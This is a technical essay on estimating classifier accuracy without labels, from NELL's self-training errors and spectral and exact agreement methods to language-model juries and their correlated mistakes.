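A fourth classifier that learns the same mistake adds very little. All four would agree on 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴) = 69.06% of inputs, whereas four independent classifiers with error rates of 8.9% would agree on 68.91%. With 20,000 phrases, this 0.15-point gap could be just large enough to distinguish from sampling noise. But it would show only that the errors are somewhat dependent, which was true of NELL's classifiers anyway. The least-dependence method can account for the gap with tiny changes to the joint error rates of three and four classifiers, and its estimate of the individual error rate rises by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

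### Why self-training tends to produce shared mistakes

NELL's design made the cases in the last two rows of the table more likely than the case in the second. Nearly all its classifiers trained on the same knowledge base, including two that the developers added later. One searched the web, starting with examples from NELL's beliefs. The other represented phrases and categories as lists of numbers, which it adjusted on every iteration to fit the current beliefs as closely as possible. A false belief could therefore influence all of these classifiers in the same round.

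NELL also trained its classifiers to agree by penalizing any difference between their answers for the same phrase. According to Giménez-García and colleagues, the pattern learner had separate parts for categories and relations from 2013 on, and NELL promoted beliefs from the category part only if the relation part agreed.

The project's leader, Tom Mitchell, said in a 2017 talk, *Never Ending Language Learning*, that two classifiers can learn from unlabeled data by training to agree, and that with three, one can calculate their accuracy from how often they agree. Both results require the classifiers to be independent in some sense.

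Training and monitoring then both depend on agreement among the classifiers. A rise in agreement among classifiers that don't learn from one another is evidence that they have become more accurate. But if the system trains its classifiers to agree, agreement should rise whether they are converging on the truth or on the same mistake.

A good argument against this conclusion starts by assuming that the views are conditionally independent given the label, so that among phrases that aren't cities, a phrase's spelling is unrelated to the words around it. A spelling classifier and a context classifier then remain conditionally independent on new phrases, even if each was trained on the other's mistakes, because one depends only on spelling and the other only on context. Retraining could make both classifiers worse, but it couldn't make their errors on new phrases coincide more often than chance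 would predict given the label. A method such as Dawid and Skene's could therefore still detect the decline.

The argument is correct, but it requires views that are more separate than NELL's were, as its mistake about "persistent cookies" shows. Among things that aren't baked goods, browser cookies have both a distinctive spelling and a distinctive context, since their names end in "cookies" and people write that they "are enabled in" a browser. This connection between the two views did no harm until NELL retrained on what it had learned from the ambiguous word, which led both views to make the same mistake.

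Some of NELL's views also used overlapping evidence. Two of the components that classified phrases used the surrounding text, although they collected it differently. The spelling classifier used a phrase's last word as a feature, and the component that represented phrases as numbers gave extra weight to the main noun, which in "cloud layer" is also the last word. Both could have learned to treat "layer" as a sign of a sports position. The developers didn't report which classifiers accepted the "layer" phrases, so we can't tell whether this happened.

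Phrases that no classifier has trained on are a better test of agreement than phrases already in the knowledge base. Classifiers that have trained on a phrase may simply reproduce the label they were given, so their agreement on it is weak evidence of how they treat other phrases. But even on new phrases, agreement is trustworthy under much the same conditions that make it safe to train classifiers to agree. When the views are closely related, the training and the accuracy estimates are likely to fail together.

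### Information from outside the loop

One remedy is to keep a classifier out of the training loop. Suppose the invented example includes a fourth classifier that doesn't learn from the knowledge base, and developers have used labeled data to measure its error rate as 10%. After the other three learn the same mistake, each one's agreement with the fourth falls from 82% to 74.8%. The agreement equation for independent errors, 2a − 1 = (1 − 2e)(1 − 2e₄), becomes 0.496 = (1 − 2e) × 0.8 and gives e = 19%, the correct error rate. The three classifiers' shared mistakes don't affect this calculation, because it compares each of them only with the fourth.

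This method requires knowing that the fourth classifier hasn't changed. Otherwise, the three-classifier formula would again attribute the errors to the wrong classifier and estimate its error rate at 19.8%. The method also assumes that the fixed classifier stays equally accurate, which is doubtful if the system moves on to more obscure phrases. NELL's closest equivalent was a component that classified images found by searching for a phrase. It had its own training procedure and didn't learn from NELL's beliefs, but it covered only categories with a recognizable appearance.

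Logical constraints can expose some shared mistakes, but only where the system has a category that conflicts with the wrong answer. Many of the people NELL mislabeled as machine-learning authors were computer scientists in other fields, such as Robert Kraut, who works on human-computer interaction. NELL had no category for authors in that field, and its developers expected that adding one would help, since few people belong to both categories.

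Constraints can also help remove errors after they are made. In *Using Markov Logic to Refine an Automatically Extracted Knowledge Base*, Jiang, Lowd and Dou present a method for cleaning a knowledge base such as NELL's. It considers all the candidate facts together, using only the original system's constraints and confidence values. But the confidence values come from the same classifiers, so if several classifiers share a mistake, the false belief may look well supported.

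Human labels are the most direct remedy, and a few can be enough to reveal the errors if people check the right phrases. In the invented example, all three classifiers agree on 73% of inputs before the shared mistake, and about one in 700 of these unanimous answers is wrong. Afterward they agree on 75.7% of inputs, and 13.3% of the unanimous answers are wrong. If someone checks 20 randomly chosen unanimous answers, the probability of finding at least one error rises from about 3% to 94%. For a rare category, the 20 should be phrases that all the classifiers accept, because otherwise nearly all of them would be correct rejections.

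NELL's users supplied an average of 2.4 labels per predicate per month, but mostly to report false beliefs they happened to notice. Such reports can correct individual mistakes, but they don't show how common mistakes are, because a category with many reports might be inaccurate or just popular with visitors to the website.

In 2010, Carlson and colleagues planned to have a person help NELL for 10 to 15 minutes a day. At ten seconds per phrase, 15 minutes is enough to check 90 phrases. At that rate, checking 20 phrases for each of NELL's eventual 754 predicates would take about five and a half months, far longer than the 67 days in which its precision fell from 90% to 57%. The checks would have to begin with the predicates most likely to have many errors, which couldn't be identified from agreement rates alone. Starting with predicates whose promotions suddenly increased, as they did for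 card games, might have worked better.

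## Finding dependent classifiers without labels

Human labels, fixed classifiers and logical constraints all add information that the classifiers' outputs don't contain. Finding shared errors from the outputs alone would require none of these. Two lines of research have tried this, and both start by assuming that the classifiers' outputs are independent given the true label. One checks whether the outputs vary together as they would under independence. The other solves the equations that follow from this assumption exactly and treats an impossible answer as evidence against independence.

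### The pattern that independence produces

Each output is +1 for yes and −1 for no. The covariance of two classifiers, rᵢⱼ, is the average product of their outputs minus the product of their average outputs. It is positive if they tend to output yes for the same phrases.

If two classifiers are conditionally independent, the covariance between their outputs is zero among cities and zero among other phrases. Across all phrases it is positive, because any classifier that beats chance outputs yes more often for cities than for other phrases. A classifier with sensitivity ψ and specificity η has an average output of 2ψ − 1 on cities and 1 − 2η on other phrases. These averages differ by 2(ψ + η − 1), or 2(2π − 1), where π is the balanced accuracy.

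If p is the share of cities, the covariance of two classifiers is p(1 − p) times the product of their gaps. Let b = 2p − 1 be the class imbalance, which is 0 when cities make up half the phrases. Then p(1 − p) = (1 − b²)/4, and

rᵢⱼ = (1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1).

Apart from the units, this is the formula for pairs of diagnostic tests. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* applies it to large sets of classifiers. The covariance of any two different classifiers is vᵢvⱼ, where vᵢ = √(1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1). A table of such products has rank one, which means that its rows are all multiples of one another. The diagonal entries of the covariance table don't fit this pattern because they are the classifiers' variances, so the method replaces them with values inferred from the other entries.

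The leading eigenvector of a matrix is the direction that the matrix stretches most. For a rank-one table, it is the list of v's, rescaled, so sorting its entries ranks the classifiers by balanced accuracy if most of them beat chance. A classifier that always answers no has zero covariance with all the others, so its entry is zero. This shows that it is useless even if the category is so rare that its error rate is only 2%.

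### Four classifiers

Suppose 20% of phrases are cities, so b = −0.6 and √(1 − b²) = 0.8. Four conditionally independent classifiers have the following properties.

| Classifier | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Average output | v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% | 95% | 95% | −0.54 | 0.72 |
| B | 85% | 95% | 90% | −0.58 | 0.64 |
| C | 70% | 90% | 80% | −0.56 | 0.48 |
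| D | 60% | 90% | 75% | −0.60 | 0.40 |

Without labels, one can measure only the average outputs and the covariances.

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 0.4608 | 0.3456 | 0.2880 |
| B | 0.4608 | – | 0.3072 | 0.2560 |
| C | 0.3456 | 0.3072 | – | 0.1920 |
| D | 0.2880 | 0.2560 | 0.1920 | – |

C's covariances with A and B are each 1.2 times D's, as the rank-one pattern requires. Three covariances are enough to find A's entry: v_A² = 0.4608 × 0.3456 / 0.3072 = 0.5184, so v_A = 0.72. Computing the eigenvector uses all the pairs, which reduces the effect of sampling noise.

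These values rank the classifiers but don't give their accuracies. A value of 0.72 means a balanced accuracy of 95% if cities make up 20% of phrases, but only 86% if they make up half. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, find the missing b by looking at three classifiers at a time. Let Tᵢⱼₖ be the average product of three outputs after subtracting each classifier's own average. If the three are conditionally independent,

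Tᵢⱼₖ = −2b(1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(2πₖ − 1).

Dividing this by vᵢvⱼvₖ leaves α = −2b/√(1 − b²), and solving for b gives b = −α/√(4 + α²). For A, B and C, T is 0.3318 and the product of the v's is 0.2212. So α = 1.5 and b = −1.5/2.5 = −0.6, the correct value. If μ is a classifier's average output, its sensitivity is then

ψ = ½[1 + μ + v√((1 − b)/(1 + b))].

For A, this is ½(1 − 0.54 + 0.72 × 2) = 0.95. A similar formula gives the specificity.

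In simulations with 10 independent classifiers, the error in b shrank with the square root of the number of inputs, the same rate as if true labels were counted. The sensitivity formula is less reliable for rare categories. If 2% of phrases belong to the category, the square root in the formula is 7, so an error of 0.02 in v changes the estimated sensitivity by 7 percentage points.

### When the pattern breaks

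With three classifiers, a rank-one table can match any three positive covariances, so there is nothing to check. Four classifiers have six covariances but only four v's, and the pattern requires

r_AB · r_CD = r_AC · r_BD = r_AD · r_BC.

All three products are 0.0885 in the example. Suppose C and D share some errors, which raises their covariance from 0.192 to 0.352. The first product rises to 0.162, and the other two stay at 0.0885. If the sample is large enough to rule out noise, this difference proves that the four classifiers aren't conditionally independent.

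It doesn't show which classifiers share errors. The first product would also be too high if A and B were the dependent pair. The table compares the two explanations, which both fit all six covariances exactly.

| Classifier | v if C and D share errors | v if A and B share errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.54 |

A is the best classifier under one explanation and C under the other. Medical statisticians had run into the same difficulty with dependent diagnostic tests.

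Sampling noise can also be larger than the covariance being measured. On 600 inputs, the sampling error of a covariance is about 0.04, but two classifiers with balanced accuracies of 55% have a true covariance of at most 0.01. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* tested 33 learning algorithms on 17 data sets. Where conditional independence roughly held, the leading eigenvalue made up more than 80% of the total, which is close to rank one. On data sets where the typical classifier barely beat chance, the first two eigenvalues averaged 51% and 15%. The paper compares this pattern to the effect of a cartel, a group of classifiers that all predict some target other than the truth. A poor fit to rank one may therefore mean that classifiers share errors, or that they are weak and the noise is relatively large.

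A single cartel gives the table rank two. If the cartel's target is unrelated to the truth, one eigenvector has nonzero entries only for the honest classifiers and the other only for the cartel, and the method uses the one with the larger eigenvalue. In simulations with 100 classifiers, 33 in a cartel, the most accurate classifier had the largest entry at least 80% of the time.

But a smaller cartel can outweigh the honest classifiers if its members are more consistent. Each classifier adds (2π − 1)² to its side, where π is its balanced accuracy, measured against the truth for honest classifiers and against the cartel's target for cartel members. If π is 70% for the honest classifiers and 95% for the cartel members, each adds 0.16 and 0.81 respectively. If the target is "yes" as often as the truth is, 17 cartel members outweigh 83 honest classifiers. In a self-training system, several classifiers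 that had learned the same mistake very well could have this effect without any malicious intent.

### Sorting classifiers into groups

With many classifiers, it becomes easier to tell which pairs are dependent, because a dependent pair breaks the pattern in many different comparisons. Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, give each pair i and j a score,

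sᵢⱼ = Σ |rᵢⱼrₖₗ − rᵢₗrₖⱼ|,

where the sum covers all other pairs k and l. Pairs that share errors tend to have high scores.

In this model, each classifier imitates one of several hidden "teachers". A teacher could be a data source or a learning method, and it can be wrong. Classifiers with different teachers are conditionally independent given the true label, but those with the same teacher share its mistakes and are independent only given its answer. A clustering program uses the scores to sort the classifiers into groups. It tries different numbers of groups and keeps the number that best fits the covariances.

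The method then estimates the accuracies in two steps. First, within each group, it treats the teacher's answer as the truth and estimates how well each classifier reproduces it. Second, it treats the teachers as independent classifiers and estimates their accuracy on the real labels.

Jaffe and colleagues simulated 20 classifiers on 10,000 inputs, with one dependent group among otherwise independent classifiers. When the dependent group had up to six members, the program recovered the groups without error and estimated sensitivities and specificities almost perfectly. With more than seven, it failed completely to find the correct groups. The proof covers a symmetric case, where its bounds guarantee a clear gap between dependent and independent pairs only if there are at least ten groups of equal size. NELL had four to six classifiers per category in the published tests, too few for this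 guarantee to apply.

On real data, the groups often matched what the classifiers' designs would suggest. The researchers trained 16 classifiers of four types to tell gamma rays from background signals. The program put the support vector machines in one group and the naive Bayes classifiers in another. It kept the random forests and logistic model trees separate, except for one pair. Balanced accuracy for the combined labels was 4 percentage points higher on average than with a method that assumed independence. On three other data sets, the gains were 4.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points.

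The largest test used data from the DREAM challenge, a competition to find cancer mutations in DNA. One of its data sets had outputs from 124 classifiers built by laboratories around the world. The true labels confirmed that high scores reliably indicated dependence in that data set. The table shows the balanced error (one minus balanced accuracy) of the combined labels.

| Data set | Majority vote | Assuming independence | Assuming independence, true accuracies known | Using detected groups |
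| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S1 | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| S2 | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| S3 | 4.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Knowing every classifier's true accuracy didn't help the method that assumed independence, so the group method probably did better because it didn't count the same evidence several times. But these results concern the combined labels. Only the simulation directly tested whether finding the groups improves the accuracy estimates.

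*Ranking and Combining Latent Structured Predictive Scores without Labeled Data* (Afshar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to dependent classifiers that give continuous scores instead of yes-or-no answers.

### One teacher for everyone

The check can't detect dependence when all the classifiers have the same teacher. The classifiers are then independent given the teacher's answer, so the covariances and third-order statistics have exactly the rank-one pattern. Every combination of outputs occurs as often as it would if the teacher's answers were the true labels, so no test based on the outputs alone could distinguish the two cases. Jaffe and colleagues note that their model can't distinguish a single teacher from the true label, but they treat this as harmless because it doesn't affect their algorithms.

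A shared teacher can make accuracy estimates much too high. Suppose the teacher has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. For each classifier, the true value of 2π − 1 is the value measured against the teacher multiplied by 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. A classifier with an estimated balanced accuracy of 95% would have a true balanced accuracy of (1 + 0.7 × 0.9)/2 = 81.5%. The ranking would still be correct, since the same factor applies to every classifier, but all the estimated accuracies would be too high.

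In NELL, the knowledge base was a teacher of this kind. If a mistake spread through it gradually, the rank-one check might fail while only some classifiers had learned the mistake and pass again once all of them had. A developer would need to track the results over time, because a pass after a period of failure could mean either that the mistake has gone away or that every classifier has learned it.

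### Exact solutions and impossible answers

Corrada-Emmanuel's approach uses the counts of how three classifiers answer together. Each input produces one of eight combinations of answers, so a program needs only eight counters. As with three diagnostic tests, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns. Eliminating six of the unknowns leaves a quadratic equation for p, the share of one label. In terms of the covariances, its two solutions are

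p = ½[1 ± T₁₂₃ / √(4r₁₂r₁₃r₂₃ + T₁₂₃²)].

For classifiers A, B and C above, this gives 20% or 80%, the correct answer and its mirror image. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) presents the exact solution as new and describes the earlier spectral solution as partial. For three classifiers, though, the two solutions are algebraically equivalent.

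The algebraic work adds a way to recognize answers that can't be right. A label's share of a finite sample must be a ratio of whole numbers between 0 and 1. Corrada-Emmanuel lists four ways the equations can violate this requirement: they may have no solution, or their solutions may be complex, fall outside the range from 0 to 1, or contain square roots that don't simplify. Majority voting provides no such warning because its estimates always look possible.

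The square-root test is the strictest. If p contains a square root that doesn't simplify, the errors in that sample can't be exactly independent. But even classifiers with no shared weaknesses nearly always have slightly correlated errors in a finite sample, just as 1,000 coin tosses rarely give exactly 500 heads. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues accept that this test has limited practical use.

The other tests miss many shared errors. The formula gives a share between 0 and 1 whenever the product r₁₂r₁₃r₂₃ is positive. If all three classifiers beat chance, their covariances are positive under independence, and shared errors only make them larger, so shared errors can't make the estimated share impossible. An impossible share requires a negative covariance, which arises when classifiers tend to err on different inputs. Shared errors can still push an estimated accuracy above 100%, for example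 if one classifier shares errors with both of the others but those two share none with each other. If all three share errors equally, the estimated share and accuracies all stay within their possible ranges.

### Three tests of 1,000 items

*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) reports three tests, each with 400 items of one label and 600 of the other. One test used two-norm, an artificial data set, and the other two used adult, a data set of census records. The table shows how many items each method assigned to the first label.

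| Test | True number | Exact solution | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-norm | 400 | 362 | 443 |
| Adult, first test | 400 | no real solution | 582 |
| Adult, second test | 400 | 211 | 538 |

On two-norm, the exact solution's accuracy estimates were all within 5 percentage points of the true values, while the majority vote's were about 6 to 10 points too high. But the exact solution contained a square root that doesn't simplify, so the strictest test would have rejected these useful estimates.

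In the first adult test, the formula gave an imaginary number, which correctly indicated that the classifiers weren't independent. One classifier had a balanced accuracy of only 55%, so its covariances with the others would have been small even if they had been independent. A slight tendency for the classifiers to err on different inputs was probably enough to make one of those covariances negative.

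The second adult test is more worrying, because the answer looked plausible. The exact solution estimated the first label's frequency at about half its true value, and one classifier's accuracy on that label at 80% when it was actually 55.5%. Corrada-Emmanuel calls this evaluation successful because the exact solution estimated the classifiers' performance better than the majority vote did. But on the first label, the majority vote was closer for two of the three classifiers. Averaged over all six accuracies, both methods were off by about 9 percentage points.

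### Searching for independent trios

In another 2023 paper, Corrada-Emmanuel used the warnings to search for trios of classifiers that were close to independent. Each classifier in a trio learned from different training examples and different features. The experiments covered 300 ways of dividing up the features of each data set, with ten rounds of training and testing for each division. Suitable trios were harder to find for the mushroom data, where the task is to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, than for adult or two-norm.

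For the trios that passed, a further filter measured how far the estimates lay from a surface that must contain the true values, however correlated the classifiers' errors are. The estimates tended to lie farther away when the errors were more correlated, but Corrada-Emmanuel describes the trend as "suggestive but not conclusive". It is also unclear how much this filter can add, because the surface consists of the estimates that reproduce how often each classifier gives each answer, and an exact solution does this automatically.

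The best of the surviving estimates were within about 1%, but even a slight correlation causes a large error near what Corrada-Emmanuel calls "blind spots." These occur where a classifier's accuracy on a label equals the overall rate at which it gives that label. The difference between these two numbers is the share of the other label multiplied by 2π − 1, so it is small when the classifier is weak or the other label is rare.

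Rare categories are therefore especially vulnerable to shared mistakes. Suppose 2% of phrases belong to a category, and two classifiers each find half of them. If both also wrongly accept the same 0.5% of phrases and few others, those shared mistakes add about as much to the classifiers' covariance as all the true members do.

### Comparing four trios

Four classifiers form four trios, and each classifier belongs to three of them, so solving the equations for every trio gives three estimates of each classifier's accuracy. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that if the three estimates agree exactly for every classifier, the classifiers' errors must be uncorrelated.

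They tested the idea on three data sets and published the runs in which the classifiers were closest to independent. On two-norm, the error correlations were tiny, and the estimates agreed to within about one percentage point and were close to the true accuracies. On a collection of emails, errors were nearly uncorrelated for one label (0.006 on average), and the estimates for that label were good. Errors were more correlated for the other label (0.067), and its estimates were inconsistent. On the mushroom data, the estimates were noisy for both labels.

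The conjecture can't be true as stated, because the estimates depend only on the classifiers' outputs, while error correlations also depend on the true labels. If we took any sample in which the estimates agree exactly and reversed the true labels of a random fifth of the items, leaving the outputs unchanged, the estimates would still agree but the errors would now be correlated. This is the single-teacher problem again, with the original labels as the teacher.

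The 2020 paper found a similar exception for programs that predict numbers instead of labels. The trios also agree if the errors of every pair have the same covariance, even if it is large. A mistake that affects all the programs equally would produce this result. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues call equal covariances unlikely, which is reasonable for programs built separately but less so for programs that learn from one another.

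### Alarms that don't assume independence

Corrada-Emmanuel's later work avoids the problem by ruling out results that don't fit the classifiers' answers, instead of estimating accuracies. For one classifier on a 1,000-item test, there are 167,668,501 possible combinations of how many items have each label and how many of those it got right. Knowing how often the classifier gave each answer reduces this to about a quarter of a million. Comparing its answers with those of other classifiers can rule out more combinations, without assuming anything about how their errors are related.

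*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* describes an alarm that uses linear programming, a standard optimization method, to check whether every classifier could have reached a minimum accuracy that the user sets. The alarm goes off only if this is impossible, so it has no false positives, but it can't detect mistakes that all the classifiers share.

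## Language models as the classifiers: label-free weights and shared errors

Developers often put the same question to several language models and treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right. NELL used its classifiers in much the same way, but there is less reason to expect language models to make independent errors. Each of NELL's classifiers had its own view of a phrase, whereas language models all receive the same full question, and most were trained on overlapping text. Of two studies from late 2026, one used agreement to decide which language models to trust, with good results, and the other measured how often language models agree on something false.

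### Nine small models as a jury

*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) combined nine small language models' answers to 1,560 questions. Each model had at most 3 billion parameters. The questions included 1,440 multiple-choice questions on science, academic subjects and everyday situations, and 120 school mathematics problems.

The method is a simplified version of Dawid and Skene's. Each language model e has a single reliability πₑ, the probability that it gives the correct answer, in place of a full confusion matrix. If z is the correct answer and there are m other candidates, the probability that language model e answers v is

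P(aₑ = v | z) = πₑ if v = z, and (1 − πₑ)/m otherwise.

All wrong answers are therefore equally likely. The language models also err independently once the correct answer is fixed, so the likelihood of all their answers to one question is

(1/(m + 1)) Σ_z Πₑ P(aₑ | z).

EM estimates each language model's reliability from unlabeled answers. In each round, it sets a model's reliability to the average probability of that model's answers.

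To choose an answer, the method asks how well each candidate would explain what the nine language models said. If v is correct, a language model that answered v contributes log πₑ, and any other contributes log((1 − πₑ)/m). Comparing the candidates then amounts to a weighted vote, in which language model e has the weight

wₑ = log(πₑm / (1 − πₑ)).

With four options, a reliability of 75% gives a weight of 2.20, and 45% gives 0.90. One language model that is right 75% of the time therefore outvotes two that are each right 45% of the time. A model that guesses at random has a reliability of 25% and a weight of zero. Below 25% the weight is negative, so a model's vote for an answer counts against that answer. The weakest of the nine models had an estimated reliability of 23%, so its weight was negative.

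Rozza and colleagues also drew eight answers from each language model and split its vote in proportion to them. If a model answered B five times and C three times, B received five-eighths of the model's weight and C received three-eighths.

### Why a third option removes the mirror image

With yes-or-no questions, unlabeled data isn't enough to distinguish good classifiers from equally consistent bad ones. Rozza and colleagues prove that this ambiguity disappears when every question has the same number of options and that number is at least three. Their proof also requires that at least three of the language models perform differently from random guessing and that the assumptions about errors hold.

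When each language model gives one answer, their proof needs only agreement rates. Let aᵢⱼ be the rate at which language models i and j agree, and aᵢⱼₖ the rate at which i, j and k all agree. Then

πₖ = 1/K + [(K − 1)/(K − 2)] · A₃/A₂,

where A₂ = aᵢⱼ − 1/K and A₃ = aᵢⱼₖ − (aᵢⱼ + aᵢₖ + aⱼₖ)/K + 2/K².

As a check, suppose three language models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. Each pair agrees with probability 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52, and all three agree with probability 0.343 + 0.027/9 = 0.346. So A₂ = 0.27, A₃ = 0.346 − 0.39 + 0.125 = 0.081, and π = 0.25 + 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.70.

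With two options, the formula divides by zero. In that case the three pairwise rates determine how often all three models agree, so A₃ is always zero. With more options, the three-way rate adds information. For example, on four-option questions, two language models that are right half the time agree on a third of the questions, and so do two that are never right. But three models that are right half the time all agree on 13.9% of the questions, while three that are never right all agree on 11.1%.

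The proof assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the options. If language models tend to choose the same wrong option, the formula treats that option's popularity as evidence that it is correct.

### Good weights

Rozza and colleagues estimated the reliabilities on half the questions, tested the weighted vote on the other half, and repeated this for ten random splits. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with three kinds of weights.

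| Evidence from each language model | Equal weights | Weights from labels | Label-free weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer | 63.0% | 73.0% | 72.3% |
| Eight sampled answers | 71.4% | 76.2% | 76.9% |

The best label-free result, 76.9%, was 2.0 points above the best single language model. Weights based on true labels gave no significant improvement, scoring 0.6 points lower (95% interval from 2.0 points lower to 0.6 points higher).

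Most of the weighted vote's advantage over the best single language model came from the 120 mathematics problems, where that model was weak and the weighted vote scored 20 points higher. On the 1,200 questions about science and everyday situations, their scores were within 0.2 points. The result is still impressive for a method that uses no correct answers, especially since an ordinary majority vote scored 12 points below the best single model.

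### Good weights without good accuracy estimates

Good weights don't require accurate reliability estimates. Rozza and colleagues tested two other label-free estimators, which Ai and colleagues had published earlier in 2026, on the multiple-choice questions. For both, estimated and true accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the nine language models. But both overestimated every model's accuracy, one by an average of 14 percentage points and the other by 10. Weighted votes based on these estimates still scored 71.3% and 71.6%, compared with about 73% for weights computed from labels.

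An invented example shows how this is possible. Suppose three language models have true accuracies of 75%, 45% and 45% on four-option questions. The first has a weight of 2.20 and the other two have a combined weight of 1.80, so the first model's answer is always chosen. If an estimator puts all three accuracies 14 points too high, at 89%, 59% and 59%, the weights become 3.19 for the first model and 2.93 for the other two combined, so every chosen answer stays the same. The error doesn't affect a developer who only wants the best combined answer, but one who is watching for a decline in accuracy would have a badly wrong figure.

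The paper compares the jury method's own estimate with the true accuracy only for the weakest language model, where the estimate was 23% and the true accuracy was 24.4%. The estimate is close, but this was an easy case, because a language model that guesses at random agrees with any other on a quarter of four-option questions, however accurate the other one is.

The method's confidence in its answers is more informative. On average, it gave its chosen answer a 99.1% probability of being correct, which implies an error rate of 0.9%, but the true error rate was 23.1%. The method was overconfident partly because it counts eight sampled answers as eight separate pieces of evidence, much as Dawid and Skene's model did with the anaesthetist who rated each form three times. When Rozza and colleagues counted the eight samples as one piece of evidence, the average confidence fell to 91.7%, still about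 15 points too high. Shared errors probably account for much of the remaining gap.

### A better fit with worse answers

EM can also settle on a solution that gets most questions wrong. When each language model gave one answer, Rozza and colleagues found such a solution on all ten splits. It gives the strongest language models very low reliabilities, which makes their votes count against the answers they chose, and it gets only about 9% of questions right. It still fits the unlabeled answers better than the useful solution, with a log-likelihood 33 to 114 units higher. The usual protection against local maxima is to run EM from several starting points and keep the best fit, but that would have selected the wrong solution. EM reached the useful solution on every split when every reliability started at 0.5, 0.6 or 0.9, but it reached the wrong one on every split when they started at 0.3.

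The method also collapsed for 58 of the 84 possible groups of only three language models when the eight samples were counted as one piece of evidence. Those 58 groups averaged 15.8% accuracy, well below random guessing. According to Rozza and colleagues, when the language models are weak, a solution in which all of them miss the correct answer can fit the data about as well as one in which some are right. Counting all eight samples prevented the collapse in every group they tested.

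Checking how often a solution chooses the most common answer can detect most of these collapses without labels. In one split, the collapsed solutions did so on only 17% of questions, compared with 67% for the others. Flagging solutions below 40% would have caught 54 of the 58 failures, with two false alarms. But this check only detects unusual fitted weights. It misses mistakes that all the language models share, because the chosen answer is then also the most common one.

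Rozza and colleagues tried to model shared mistakes by giving each question a "lure", a wrong answer that attracts a group of language models, and estimating how susceptible each language model was to it. With single answers this changed almost nothing, and with eight samples it lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 points. The language models did share mistakes. When two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 10 to 12 percentage points more often than independence predicts. But in unlabeled data a popular answer could be either the lure or the truth, so the more realistic model didn't help tell them apart.

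### False agreement

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used labels to measure how many mistakes go undetected because models agree. They had 15 language models, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, judge claims from five data sets as true or false. They recorded each model's yes-or-no answer and also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on labeled claims to predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true.

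They define false agreement as the share of false claims that both members of a pair accept. It is the joint error rate restricted to false claims. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors,

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the additional overlap from correlation. The table applies the formula to pairs with equal error rates and a correlation of 0.3.

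| Error rate of each on false claims | If independent | Added by correlation | False agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 4.00% | 4.80% | 8.80% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.43% | 1.68% |
| 2% | 0.04% | 0.59% | 0.63% |

Correlated errors account for about half of the false agreement at an error rate of 20% and almost all of it at 2%. As language models improve, false agreement becomes rarer, but a larger share of it comes from correlated errors.

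In the experiments, an average of 13.3% of false claims were accepted by both language models in a pair, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer yes too often. With one type of probe, the figure was 9.1%. The probes did better because they made fewer mistakes, even though their errors were slightly more correlated (0.28, compared with 0.25 for the adjusted answers).

Choosing language models from different families (such as Llama and Qwen), a common precaution against shared errors, made little difference. For the same type of probe, it lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9%. For a second type, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether its members came from the same family.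 The least correlated pair was sometimes a poor choice because its members were less accurate. On a data set of simple factual statements, that pair had 4.9% false agreement, compared with 0.6% for the best pair.

These language models made a fair number of mistakes, which limits how far the result applies. According to the formula, if both error rates were 2%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce false agreement by about a quarter. Mixing families could therefore be more useful for very accurate language models, if it lowered their correlation as much.

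### How strongly do language models' errors correlate?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of language models on public benchmarks and found substantial agreement on wrong answers. Two Llama models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong, an unsurprising result because Meta built one from the other's language component. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so results from nine small models may not apply to the strongest systems.

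Some later measurements show even stronger overlap in errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), language models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) had three language models from different companies decide whether short descriptions of grants named research as the purpose. All three differed from the human reference on 3.8% of a sample of 651 texts, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.38 and 0.45. The result depends partly on the human reference, because three people who read the same texts gave the same answer on only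 77% of them. But under every version of the reference, the models erred together far more often than independence predicts.

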